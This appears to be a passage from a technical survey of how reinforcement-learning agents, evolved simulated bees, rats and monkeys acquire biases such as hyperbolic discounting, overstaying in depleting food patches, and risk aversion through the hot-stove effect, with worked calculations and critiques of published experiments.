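Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* points out that economists had been using "hyperbolic discounting" to mean two different things. One is being more patient in a problem with distant rewards than in a separate problem with near ones, as Sozou's agent is. The other is growing less patient about the same rewards as they approach, which his agent doesn't do. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that his model even predicts the opposite. A person who had decided to do her taxes on 1 April, rather than face a longer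 job on the 15th, should become more determined as the date approached. With Sozou's exponential belief, the gap between the values of the two options widens, but their ratio stays the same.

An experimenter could misread this agent as easily as the power discounter in AIXIjs. At the start of an episode, it prefers 10 units after 1 step to 15 after 3, but if she offers it the same pair ten steps later, it prefers the 15. The simple reversal test would also show a change in preference, and only the stricter test would show that the agent is consistent.

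Uncertainty about when a reward will arrive can produce the familiar switch from patient to impatient choices. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. Suppose raspberries worth 10 should ripen at hour 10 and blackberries worth 12 at hour 15, and each has a 6 per cent chance per hour of ripening early. Other birds may strip the bushes, at a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour. At the start, the expected value is 5.9 for the blackberries and 5.3 for the raspberries. If neither has ripened by hour 8, the values are 8.1 and 8.4, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. Much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and by hour 8 part of that chance has passed. The switch looks like a lapse of self-control, but it increases the bird's expected reward if fruit sometimes ripens early. A bird that kept the habit where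 fruit always ripened on time would do worse by switching.

### Policies that take elapsed time into account

The deep agent in the Atari experiments doesn't update its belief about the risk as it survives. Its policy depends only on the state, and it applies the same k at step 500 as at step 0. This could not show up in Pathworld, because the agent made its only decision at the start. In a longer task, an agent that started with k = 0.05 should use a k of about 0.008 after surviving 100 steps.

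In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) criticised the agent on these grounds and developed a method in which values depend on elapsed time as well as on the state. They assumed that the agent knows how its environment works, and trained a neural network to satisfy the equation that holds for the optimal values. Their discount function is slightly steeper than a hyperbola, because hyperbolic discounting can give infinite values in a task that never ends.

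In one simulation, the agent moves a point along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a large one far away on the other. At first, when the risk of termination may be high, it goes to the small reward unless it is already near the large one. Once it has survived for some time, it sets off for the large reward. In between, it does best to stay still, because moving carries a small penalty and the risk is still too high to justify the long trip. In another simulation, the agent spends its income early on and starts investing it later. An exponential discounter's values do not change over time in either task.

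Schultheis and colleagues call these changes preference reversals and say that the earlier deep agent cannot produce them. That is correct if a reversal means choosing differently in the same state as time passes. But these changes run from impatient to patient, and a consistent agent would have foreseen them. A naive policy that applies an unchanged hyperbola at each new state can produce a different kind of reversal, in which the agent plans for the larger reward and then takes the smaller one when it is near.

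*Decoupling Time and Risk* corrects the deep agent by changing the weights on its layers during the episode. At step t, it multiplies the weight on each γ by γ^t and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is equivalent to the survival update. In the example with five discount factors, each starts with a fifth of the weight, and after ten steps γ = 0.9 has 92 per cent of it. The agent then values 15 units after 3 steps at 10.5 and 10 units after 1 step at 8.8, so it prefers the 15 units, as it originally planned.

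The experimenters compared agents on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game. All the hyperbolic agents used ten discount factors and k = 0.05.

| The time-consistent agent compared with | Games on which it did better, of 50 | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperbolic agent with fixed weights | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same agent, with the time step as an extra input | 33 | 8.0% |
| An agent that learns ten horizons but acts on the largest γ | 36 | 17.0% |
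| An agent with a single γ of 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test of consistency, since both agents in it can see how much time has passed. That information alone seems to account for more than half of the median improvement in the first row. The agents in the last two rows could not see the time, so it is hard to say how much of their deficit comes from exponential discounting. Changing the weights also makes the agent more patient as a game goes on. The experimenters scored the agents by total reward, so some of the remaining 8 per cent may come from patience rather than consistency.

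*Decoupling Time and Risk* also reports preference reversals in a simulated investment task, but the evidence for them is weak. An investor can pay for one goal halfway through 30 periods and another, worth twice as much, at the end. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 achieved the early goal in 44 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. The hyperbolic agent's discount weight on the late goal is 70 per cent of its weight on the early one, and the exponential agent's is 86 per cent. An exponential agent with γ of about 0.977 would also have a ratio of 70 per cent, so steeper discounting could explain the result without a preference reversal.

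### An ordinary learner trained under varying risk

None of these experiments shows hyperbolic discounting arising through ordinary training. Kurth-Nelson and Redish built in the spread of discount factors, and the two Atari studies built in the hyperbolic discount function. Schultheis and colleagues gave their agent the distribution of ending times. The Pathworld experiment came closest to the right conditions, but its agent faced varying risk only after training. A direct test would train a standard agent on undiscounted reward, in episodes whose hazard rate varied and was hidden from the agent.

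The theory suggests that such an agent would learn to choose differently depending on how long an episode has lasted. Suppose half of all training episodes continue with probability 0.5 at each step and the other half with probability 0.9. Some episodes start at a fork, with 10 units one step away and 15 units three steps away. In others, the agent reaches an identical fork after a ten-step corridor. At the early fork, the 10 units are worth 7.0 on average and the 15 units 6.4, so the agent should learn to take the 10. Nearly all episodes that last to the end of the corridor are ones with the 0.9 probability. There, the 10 units are worth 9.0 on average and the 15 units 10.9, so the agent should learn to take the 15.

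The agent can get this right without reasoning about risk, because its value estimates for the late fork come only from episodes that lasted that long and so already include the survival update. But it must be able to tell the forks apart, either by their appearance or by remembering the corridor.

An agent without memory that sees two identical forks must treat them alike. If the two kinds of episode are equally common, it earns more by taking the 10 at both, because only about 17 per cent of episodes get through the corridor. It would then take the 10 at the late fork even though the 15 is worth more there. If it could close off the branch with the 10 before entering the corridor, it should learn to do so, because from there the 15 is worth 1.9 and the 10 is worth 1.6. Left with both branches open, it would take the 10. This would be an acquired preference reversal caused by the missing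 memory, with no hyperbolic discounting in the objective.

To test these predictions, an experimenter could train one group of agents under varying risk and another under a constant hazard rate equal to the first group's mean. Each group would include agents with and without memory. The experimenter could then offer both groups the same choices early and late in an episode, with and without the option to commit. Agents trained under constant risk should choose the same way at both times. Episodes would have to end at random, regardless of what the agent did. Otherwise, as Fedus and colleagues note, the hazard rate would depend partly on the agent's policy and would change as the agent learned to avoid danger.

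## Deep-learning agents that stay too long in a depleting food patch

A bird feeding in a bush finds fewer berries the longer it stays. It can keep picking or fly to a fresh bush, eating nothing on the way. Biologists call this problem patch foraging. It is useful for studying impatience because they can calculate the best moment to leave. A bird that leaves too late is taking small rewards now and postponing larger ones that require a journey. Researchers have trained ordinary deep RL agents on the same problem, with a single discount factor and no hyperbolic formula in the objective.

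### The marginal value theorem

In 1976, the biologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, a rule for when to leave a patch. An animal maximizes its long-run average reward by leaving when the patch's reward rate falls below the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

To derive the rule, suppose all patches are alike. Write g(T) for the total reward from T steps in a patch and t for the travel time to the next one. Each cycle of feeding and travelling takes T + t steps, so the average reward per step is g(T)/(T + t). This average is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives

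g′(T) = g(T)/(T + t)

The left side is the patch's reward per step at the moment of leaving, and the right side is the average reward per step over the cycle. Staying another step raises the average if that step yields more than the average, and lowers it if the step yields less.

Longer journeys between patches reduce the average rate of reward, so the animal should stay longer in each patch when patches are far apart. If some patches start out richer, it should stay longer in those but leave every patch when its rate of reward has fallen to the same level.

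### How discounting delays the departure

The theorem ignores discounting. An idealised case shows how much difference a discount factor makes. Suppose a patch pays 1 unit per step at first, its pay falls by 1 per cent with each step, and the journey to a fresh patch takes 50 steps. After n steps the patch pays e^(−x), where x = 0.01n. If time is treated as continuous, the agent has by then collected 100(1 − e^(−x)) units, and the whole cycle takes 100x + 50 steps. The theorem's condition is therefore

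e^(−x) = (1 − e^(−x))/(x + 0.5)

which simplifies to e^x = 1.5 + x. The solution is x ≈ 0.86, so the agent should leave after about 86 steps, when the patch pays 0.42 units per step.

Now let the agent discount with γ = e^(−0.01), or about 0.99, and write W for the discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch. Leaving now is worth e^(−0.5) · W, because the fresh patch is 50 steps away. Staying one more step earns e^(−x) but postpones everything else by a step, which costs about 1 per cent of the value of leaving. The agent should go when the two are equal:

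e^(−x) = 0.01 · e^(−0.5) · W

W itself consists of the reward from one patch, which shrinks by 1 per cent per step through depletion and another 1 per cent through discounting, plus the value of the patch after that:

W = (1 − e^(−2x))/0.02 + e^(−x−0.5) · W

Solving the second equation for W and substituting it into the first gives e^x + e^(−x) = 2e^0.5, or about 3.30. This gives x ≈ 1.085, so the agent should leave after about 109 steps. At that point leaving is worth 33.8 units, and the patch yields 1 per cent of that, or 0.34 units, per step.

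The same calculation for other discount factors gives the following.

| γ | Best leaving step | Loss of long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 86 | None |
| 0.999 | 88 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.995 | 96 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 109 | 1.5% |
| 0.98 | 140 | 6.6% |

Staying 23 steps too long reduces the average reward by only 1.5 per cent, so if an undiscounted learner learned to leave this late, training would do little to correct it.

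### DeepMind's foraging agents

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues tested whether deep RL agents forage as the theorem predicts. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and the study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. The agent foraged on a flat field, 32 metres square, in a three-dimensional simulated world. It started midway between two half-spheres that served as patches. A patch gave a reward of 1/30 of a unit at first, and the reward fell by 1 per cent with each step the agent spent inside. When the agent entered one patch, the other refilled immediately. Each patch darkened from white to black as it ran down, so the agent could see the current reward instead of having to estimate it.

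The agents learned by maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), a model-free algorithm, which does not learn to predict how the environment works. One network estimates Q-values, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with higher Q-values more likely. The policy network had a memory layer, so it could take earlier steps into account. The experimenters trained 12 agents, three at each of four values of γ, for 120 million steps each, and varied the distance to the patches between 5 and 12 metres across training episodes. They then tested each agent on 50 episodes at each of four distances (6, 8, 10 and 12 metres).

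The agents learned to forage sensibly. They left a patch after 121.7 steps on average and took 57.7 steps to reach the next. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches, which is the direction of change the theorem predicts.

But the agents left the patch late. The experimenters calculated when the reward from the patch would fall below each agent's average reward per step. The agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps past that point, with a standard error of 2.7.

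That comparison uses undiscounted reward, which the agents were not trained to maximise, so Wispinski and colleagues calculated a second benchmark for each γ. They simulated an agent that either left the patch at once or took one more step of reward, and then alternated between fixed periods of feeding and travel for 5,000 steps. They looked for the feeding period at the end of which both choices had the same discounted return. They took the travel time from the trained agents' behaviour. The idealised case above uses the same reasoning but is only an illustration, with a round number for travel time and a γ chosen for convenience.

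Against the discounted benchmark, the agents overstayed by only 0.9 steps on average, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.74). Overstaying also fell by about 2.8 steps for every 0.001 increase in γ. The paper calls γ the "discount rate", so the agents with higher discount rates, which it describes as closer to the theorem, are the more patient ones. In economics, a higher discount rate means less patience.

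Most of the overstaying therefore looks like a built-in bias, because the experimenters chose γ and the agents learned roughly the behaviour that is optimal under it.

### What the discount factor leaves unexplained

The 0.9-step result has a standard error of 2.8 steps, so it is compatible with leaving anywhere from about 5 steps too early to 7 steps too late and does not prove that the agents were optimal. There were only three agents per γ, and a linear fit to γ explains less than half of the variation in overstaying among the 12 agents.

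The average also hides errors in opposite directions. Against the discounted benchmark, the agents stayed significantly too long at 6 and 8 metres and left significantly too early at 12 metres. The difference at 10 metres was not significant. The agents stayed longer when the patches were further apart, but the increase was too small, possibly because each agent had to learn a single policy for the whole range of distances and partly settled on a compromise. This insufficient adjustment to distance is a better candidate for an acquired bias than the average overstaying, because γ does not explain it.

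A hyperbolic discounter could show a similar pattern, because it discounts more steeply than an exponential discounter over short journeys and less steeply over long ones. Nothing in the training objective would have encouraged hyperbolic discounting, and incomplete adjustment to distance is a simpler explanation, but the experiment could not rule out hyperbolic discounting. Wispinski and colleagues assumed an exponential discount with the training γ and checked whether the leaving times fitted it. They did not test other discount functions or give the agents a direct choice between a sooner and a later reward.

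Imprecise timing can also make late departures optimal. In the idealised case without discounting, leaving 30 steps too early reduces the average reward by 4.6 per cent, while leaving 30 steps too late reduces it by only 2.5 per cent. An agent that cannot control its timing exactly should therefore aim to leave a little late. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 steps, the best average leaving time rises from 86 steps to between 93 and 94 steps. The MPO agents choose actions partly at random, and their leaving times varied from visit to visit, but neither of the study's benchmarks accounts for this variation.

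Wispinski and colleagues also examined one trained agent's network for signs of how it decided to leave. Activity in some memory units rose during a visit and reached a similar level just before most departures. It rose faster in visits that ended early, and it rose higher before the agent left when the next patch was further away. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys behave in a partly similar way, though the speed of their rise also changes with travel time. In theory, a signal that builds up to an adjustable threshold can approximate the theorem's rule. The experimenters caution that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily decide this way.

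### Foragers that learn a world model

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue that good timing depends on anticipating what will happen. They compared three algorithms on a two-dimensional version of the task with the same 1 per cent decay and patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and trains its policy on 15-step sequences generated by that model. The other two, PPO and R2D2, are model-free.

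R2D2 failed to learn the task. DreamerV2 came close to the theorem's leaving times at all four distances, but it tended to stay too long at three or more of them. PPO stayed much too long at every distance, and it stayed longest at the shortest distance, where it should have left soonest.

Discounting can explain very little of this overstaying, because the journeys were short. With 9 steps of travel, the best leaving time is about 40 steps without discounting, 41 with DreamerV2's γ of 0.995, and 43 with γ of 0.99. Fonseca and colleagues do not report PPO's γ, but any value in the usual range would add only a few steps. Discounting should also cause more overstaying at longer distances.

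PPO may therefore leave patches late because it acquired a bias, or because it had not finished learning. The agents trained for 1.5 million steps, about an eightieth of what DeepMind's agents had, and the experimenters did not tune any of the algorithms. Their benchmark also assumes that the agent walks straight to the next patch, but PPO wandered, and an agent that travels slowly should stay longer. If a journey that could take 3 steps takes 50, the best stay rises from about 24 steps to 86. Wandering cannot fully explain the late departures, because PPO wandered more when patches were farther apart, yet its stays were shorter.

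The comparison is also too narrow to show that foragers need a world model. DeepMind's MPO agents came close to their discounted benchmark without one. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes model-free agents that learned to remember patches and return to them in a more complex world, where they had to manage hunger, thirst and fatigue. These agents earned reward for keeping those needs low rather than for emptying patches quickly, so their behaviour cannot be compared directly with the theorem's predictions. A world model may still help an agent learn when to leave a patch from less experience, which would fit DreamerV2's advantage over PPO after short training.

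### Rats tested on foraging and on delayed choices

Animals overstay too, and their discount functions are unknown. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same impatience explains both overstaying and the preference for smaller, sooner rewards. Their rats pressed a lever for sugar water, and each press in a patch yielded less than the one before. A rat could leave the patch by poking its nose into a hole at the back of the chamber. After a delay simulating travel time, a second lever gave access to a full patch.

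The experimenters changed one feature of the task at a time to separate several explanations for staying too long. Rats might dislike leaving a patch, value a double portion at less than twice a single one, misjudge delays, or discount delayed rewards.

| What changed | What the marginal value theorem predicts | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, from 10 to 30 seconds | Stay longer | Stayed 1.9 presses longer |
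| Depletion, from 8 to 16 microlitres per press | Leave earlier | Left 2.6 presses earlier |
| All rewards and delays doubled | No change in presses | Stayed 1.9 presses longer |
| 3 seconds of waiting moved from after the reward to before it | No change | Left 2.3 presses earlier |
| Delay after the reward, from 3 to 12 seconds | Leave earlier | Left 1.4 presses earlier |

In the first three experiments the rats also overstayed, by 2 to 4.4 presses on average. The third and fourth experiments are the most informative about the cause. Overstaying caused by a dislike of leaving should not depend on the scale of the task or on whether a delay comes before or after the reward. Overstaying caused by a diminishing taste for sugar water should not depend on the placement of the delay either. Overstaying caused by discounting should depend on both scale and placement. It might also depend on both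 if the rats habitually ignored the delay after a reward, but the fifth experiment counts against that explanation, because the rats responded to a longer delay and did not overstay more because of it.

The eight rats from the fifth experiment then did a delayed-choice task. One lever gave 40 microlitres after 1 second, and the other gave 40, 80 or 120 microlitres after a delay of up to 6 seconds. Kane and colleagues fitted ten models to the results. The best-fitting model in both tasks was a weighted sum of two exponential discounters, one steep and one shallow, which they call quasi-hyperbolic. It fit best even after a penalty for having four adjustable parameters, when most of the other models had two. It resembles Kurth-Nelson and Redish's population of micro-agents, but with only two agents.

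A stricter test used a discount function fitted to a rat's behaviour in one task to predict its behaviour in the other. For three of the eight rats, the function fitted to foraging predicted delayed choices better than the function fitted to the choices themselves. For all eight, the function fitted to delayed choices predicted less overstaying in the foraging task than the rat showed. These results give modest support for a common cause, from a small group of animals.

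An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys a foraging task mixed with delayed choices. The monkeys were much more patient when foraging. The hyperbolic discount parameter from their delayed choices fitted their patch-leaving badly, while an undiscounted foraging formula fitted it well. Day-to-day changes in patience in the two tasks were also unrelated. Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier studies failed to connect the tasks because they tried only discount functions with a single parameter and counted only the next reward in delayed choices. However, for six of Kane and colleagues' own eight rats, the version that counted only the next reward predicted foraging better than the version that counted all future rewards.

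### Applying the rat design to artificial agents

An experimenter could run the same set of tests on trained agents, whose γ she would know. She could also remove discounting from the objective by using average-reward RL, as Wispinski and colleagues suggest, in which the agent learns to maximise its reward per step. If agents trained this way still left late, γ could not be the reason.

Doubling every reward and delay could help distinguish discounting from imprecise timing as the cause of late leaving. In the idealised case, the patch would then lose 0.5 per cent per step and the journey would take 100 steps. An undiscounted agent should double its stay, from 86 steps to 172. An agent with γ = 0.99 should extend its stay from 109 steps to about 280, because its horizon stays the same while the task gets longer. An agent that left late only because of imprecise timing should not show this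 extra increase if its timing errors grew in proportion to the delays.

The same agents could then make single choices between a small patch nearby and a richer one farther away, in episodes of fixed length where neither patch refills. Their indifference points would give a discount function, which could be compared with the one that best explains their leaving times. The agents would need some practice with these choices, as the rats did, because a network trained only on refilling patches may not treat the new task as a choice at all. The practice would have to be limited so that it doesn't change the preferences being tested.

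Agents trained without discounting would probably have acquired a general impatience if they both overstayed and favoured the nearer patch, and if one discount function predicted both behaviours. If they overstayed but chose well between single patches, the cause would more likely be how they had learned to time their departures.

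## Simulated bees and bandit learners that become risk-averse

The foragers in the patch experiments could see how much a patch still yielded, but a bee choosing between two kinds of flower has to land on them to find out. What it learns therefore depends on which flowers it visits. This can make a learner risk-averse even if its only objective is to maximize its average nectar intake.

Bumblebees avoid flowers whose nectar varies in amount. In experiments by the biologist Leslie Real, every blue flower held 2 microlitres of sugar solution, while a third of the yellow flowers held 6 microlitres and the rest held none. Both colours averaged 2 microlitres, but the bees made about 85 per cent of their visits to blue flowers. The usual explanation is a curved utility function, in which each extra microlitre is worth less than the one before. If nectar were worth the square root of its volume,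 for example, a blue flower would be worth 1.41 and a yellow one 0.82 on average. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Niv, Joel and colleagues described simulated bees that avoided variable flowers without a curved utility function.

### How the simulated bees evolved

Each bee flies over a field of blue and yellow squares and makes 100 landings in its life. On the way down, it repeatedly chooses whether to keep its heading or turn at random. A small neural network makes this choice based on the share of each colour in the bee's view. After each landing, the network receives the amount of nectar as input, and a learning rule changes the weight for each colour. The weights come to track how much nectar the bee can expect from that colour.

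Niv and colleagues did not write the learning rule themselves. They fixed only its general form:

change in weight = η · (A·V·P + B·V + C·P + D)

V is the input signal for the colour, P is the network's output and η is the learning rate. Each bee's 28 "genes" set η, the numbers A to D, and the network's connections and starting weights. A genetic algorithm began with 100 random sets of genes. Bees that gathered more nectar had more offspring, and the algorithm mixed and mutated their genes for 500 generations. Offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

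During evolution, every flower of one colour held 0.7 microlitres of nectar. A fifth of the other colour's flowers held 1 microlitre and the rest held nothing, an average of 0.2. The better colour varied at random between generations, and the colours swapped contents at some point in the second or third quarter of each bee's life. A fixed preference for blue or yellow would therefore have helped little, and bees that learned quickly gathered more nectar.

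Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned from reward, with high learning rates of around 0.8. For the colour the bee has just visited, the evolved rule is close to the standard one in RL:

new estimate = old estimate + η · (reward − old estimate)

The other terms also change the weight of the colour the bee did not visit. A positive D strengthens that weight at every landing, which makes the bee explore more.

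### Risk aversion in a world without risk

Niv and colleagues then tested 200 evolved bees in a new field, where every flower of one colour held 0.5 microlitres of nectar, while half the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre and the rest held none. The averages were equal, but the bees consistently preferred the constant flowers.

The bees could have evolved this preference directly, because the constant flowers had also been the richer ones. To rule that out, the experimenters evolved five new populations in a world where one colour of flower always held 0.8 microlitres of nectar and the other always held 0.3. These bees first met variable flowers in the test, and they too strongly preferred the constant ones. Selection had not favoured seeking or avoiding risk, so their risk aversion was a by-product of the learning rule.

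This happens because the learning rate is 0.8. A bee that expects 0.5 microlitres from a variable flower and finds it empty lowers its estimate to 0.1. It then mostly visits constant flowers, and the estimate stays at about 0.1 because the bee collects no new evidence about variable ones. If it occasionally returns to a variable flower and finds it full, the estimate rises to 0.82, but the next empty one lowers it to 0.16.

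The experimenters also put an evolved network and its learning rule into a small wheeled robot with a camera, which foraged in an arena lined with coloured "flowers". The robot learned quickly and was risk-averse, like the simulated bees. This suggests the behaviour persists despite noisy sensors and continuous movement, but a run of 20 foraging trials is too short to measure how strong the aversion was.

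### The hot-stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March named this mechanism the hot-stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. The effect shows most clearly in a bandit task, where the learner repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it must discover.

Suppose a safe option always pays 1, and a risky one pays 0 or 2 with equal chance. A greedy learner, which always picks the option with the higher estimate, starts with an estimate of 1 for both and tries the risky option first. Its learning rate is 0.5. If the first try pays 0, the estimate for the risky option falls to 0.5 and the learner switches to the safe option for good. If it pays 2, the estimate rises to 1.5, but a zero on the next try would lower it to 0.75. The estimate always stays below 2 and a zero halves it, so the first zero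 brings it below 1 and the learner abandons the risky option. The chance that it is still choosing the risky option after n tries is 1 in 2^n, or about 1 in 1,000 after ten tries.

When the two options have equal averages, abandoning the risky one doesn't lower the learner's expected reward. But half of greedy learners would also abandon an option that paid 0 or 4, even though it pays twice as much on average as the safe one, because their first try would pay 0.

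Lowering the learning rate does not prevent a purely greedy learner from becoming risk-averse. With a rate of 0.1, a zero on the first try lowers the estimate to 0.9. Early luck delays this, but seven zeros in a row would bring any estimate below 1, and such a run eventually happens. A smaller learning rate helps much more if the learner also keeps exploring.

### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

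Niv and colleagues prove that risk aversion follows from the simple version of the learning rule, without the extra terms that evolved in their bees. They divide a bee's visits into cycles, each starting with a visit to a variable flower and followed by any number of visits to constant ones. The bee's estimate W for the variable flower does not change until it goes back, so it has the same chance p(W) of going back on every trial. On average it returns after 1/p(W) trials. The share of visits to variable flowers is therefore

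f = 1 / E[1/p(W)]

where E is the average over the estimates that the bee holds after its visits to variable flowers.

For example, suppose good and bad visits to variable flowers are equally common, and the bee's chance of going back on each trial is 0.9 after a good visit and 0.1 after a bad one. These chances average 0.5, but the bee takes an average of 1.1 trials to return after a good visit and 10 after a bad one. The overall average is 5.6 trials, so only 18 per cent of its visits are to variable flowers. The bee soon tests a high estimate and can correct it, but a low estimate can persist for a long time because the bee rarely goes back to test it.

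A higher learning rate makes the estimate swing more widely. Its variance is 67 per cent of the payoffs' variance at a rate of 0.8, and 5 per cent at 0.1. The proof shows that wider swings reduce f if 1/p(W) is convex, which means roughly that a fall in the estimate lengthens the wait by more than an equal rise shortens it. Under that condition, if the averages are equal, f is below one half at any learning rate above zero.

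The next table applies the formula to a safe payoff of 1 and a risky payoff of 0 or 2. The learner chooses the risky option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m(W−1))), where m sets how strongly the learner favours the option with the higher estimate. If one estimate is one unit higher than the other, the learner picks that option 95 per cent of the time when m = 3 and 73 per cent of the time when m = 1.

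| Learning rate | Risky choices, little exploration (m = 3) | Risky choices, more exploration (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 49% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 50% |

March linked high learning rates to risk aversion in simulations in 1996. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) acknowledge this in *Evolution of reinforcement learning in foraging bees* and found the same link in their own simulations. When they fixed the bees' learning rate at different values, higher rates produced more risk aversion. They also predict that real bees that learn faster should be more risk-averse, which an experimenter could check by measuring learning speed and risk aversion in the same bees.

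The proof covers less than Niv and colleagues suggest when they extend it to any temporal-difference learner with a learning rate above zero. In an earlier conference paper with the same main title, Niv, Joel, Meilijson and Ruppin (2001) state the convexity condition as part of the result, and a common exploration rule violates that condition. Suppose a learner remembers only the latest payoff from each option and picks the option with the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time, however large the difference. A risky option that pays 1.05 on 95 per cent of tries and 0 on the rest averages about 1, the same as the safe option. The learner takes an average of 1.1 trials to choose the risky option again after a win and 10 trials after a zero. The overall average is 1.56 trials, so it chooses the risky option 64 per cent of the time. The same mechanism makes this learner risk-seeking, because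 most of its experiences with the risky option are slightly better than the safe payoff.

### When an optimal learner avoids risk

Denrell later argued, in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), that even a risk-neutral learner with an optimal learning policy can come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same average. This would mean that the aversion doesn't require a crude learning rule.

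A task with three choices illustrates this. The safe option pays 1, and the risky option pays either 2 or 0. The learner doesn't know the probability of getting 2 and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Trying the risky option first is worth 3.33 over the three choices, compared with 3 for always playing safe, because the learner can continue if the option turns out well. If the first try pays 0, the learner should expect only 0.67 from the next. Trying the risky option again and then choosing whichever option looks better is worth 1.67 over the two remaining choices, compared with 2 for playing safe, so the learner should switch to the safe option.

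If the true probability is one half, the two options are equally good, but half of the optimal learners abandon the risky option after one try. At the last choice, a quarter prefer the risky option, a quarter are indifferent because they have seen one 2 and one 0, and half prefer the safe option. Those who stopped were unlucky, but they made no mistake, because given what they had seen, exploring further would have lowered their expected reward. Their policy maximises the average reward over all the probabilities they might have faced. It would be a bias only under an objective that took the true probability into account.

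It is less clear that the bees' learning was optimal. Niv and colleagues call the evolved rules "(near-)optimal", but they concede in their conference paper that they have no rigorous proof and rely on the agreement between evolutionary runs. They also tried to evolve bees in a world where both flower colours gave variable rewards. No learning emerged even after thousands of generations, so they could not see whether evolution would have reduced risk aversion when risk was common.

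An experimenter can separate the hot-stove effect from a curved utility function by showing the learner what reward the rejected option would have given. The learner then corrects a low estimate on the next trial, so with rewards of 0 or 2 it should choose the risky option half the time, while a learner with a curved utility function would still avoid that option.

### Probability matching

The evolved bees also showed probability matching, which means choosing options in proportion to their probability of reward. Niv and colleagues set the reward at 1 microlitre for both colours but gave each colour a different probability of containing it. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, matching predicts two visits to the better colour for each visit to the other, and with 0.8 and 0.2 it predicts four. The bees came close to both ratios but visited the better colour slightly less often than predicted.

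An animal foraging alone gets less nectar by matching. When the two colours yield averages of 0.8 and 0.4 microlitres, a bee that matches collects 0.67 microlitres per visit on average, while one that has found the better colour and stays with it collects 0.8. Biologists had explained matching as a response to competition, because the best flowers are less rewarding when every bee goes to them. In earlier simulations by Anil Seth, agents that evolved alone chose only the better source, and matching appeared only among competitors. Niv and colleagues' bees evolved and foraged alone, so competition cannot explain their matching.

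Fast learning can produce matching. In the extreme case, a bee with a learning rate of 1 remembers only the latest result for each colour. It chooses the colour with the higher estimate and picks at random when the estimates are equal. If one colour is full with probability p and the other with probability q, it visits them in the ratio (1 − q) to (1 − p). At 0.8 and 0.2 this gives exactly four to one, as matching predicts. At 0.8 and 0.4 it gives three to one, and some exploration would bring that closer to the two to one that matching predicts.

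In this simplified model, agreement with matching depends on the reward probabilities. At 0.4 and 0.1, matching again predicts a visit ratio of four to one, but the bee's ratio would be only three to two. The evolved bees may therefore follow a different rule that happens to resemble matching in the two conditions tested. Testing them on two colours with low reward probabilities would help show whether they do.

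### Agents trained to be sensitive to risk

Designers can also make an agent risk-averse on purpose. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the standard learning rule so that good and bad surprises have different effects. If δ is the difference between what the agent received and what it expected, they multiply the usual update by

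2 / (1 + e^(−βδ))

With β = 0, the factor is 1 and the rule is the ordinary one. With β = −1, a payoff one unit below the estimate has 1.46 times its usual effect, and a payoff one unit above has 0.54 times. For normally distributed payoffs, the estimate settles at the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so an agent with β = −1 values an option with a variance of 0.5 at 0.25 below its mean. This risk aversion is built into the rule through β.

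In one test, agents had to cross a windy grid to reach a reward while avoiding water. Agents with lower β took longer routes and spent less time in the water, but the most risk-averse one sometimes failed to reach the reward.

Delétang and colleagues also tested five agents on a bandit task with one arm that gave a guaranteed payoff and one risky arm. They drew the guaranteed payoff and the risky arm's average at random for each episode of 20 choices. The agents were networks with memory that had been meta-trained, meaning trained on many such tasks so that they learned how to learn within an episode. By the last choice, agents with negative β mostly chose the risky arm only when its average was higher than the guaranteed payoff, while agents with positive β mostly accepted a lower average.

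The agent with β = 0 should have been risk-neutral, but it was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues believe that random exploratory actions during training caused this, but they report no experiment that varied exploration. Denrell's argument may also explain it. An optimal player with only 20 choices will sometimes abandon the risky arm after bad luck, so its last choices, averaged over many episodes, may look risk-averse when the two arms are equally good. Comparing the agent with an exactly calculated optimal player would show how much of the agent's risk aversion this effect explains.

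A follow-up study suggests that early abandonment is not the only cause of such deviations. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, gave agents a full description of two urns of coloured marbles and a single choice between them, so there was nothing to explore. The agents with β = 0 were still not quite risk-neutral. The researchers suggest that the cause may be noise in gradient-based training or the tendency of RL algorithms to overestimate values, but they leave the question open.

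In this study, β changed the training environment instead of the learning rule. To produce a risk-averse agent, the experimenters made the agent's least-valued outcomes more likely during training. The agent then avoided variable urns in the ordinary environment. Its caution was optimal where it was trained and became a bias only when the environment changed, as with impatience learned under a high hazard rate.

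### Learned attitudes to the unfamiliar

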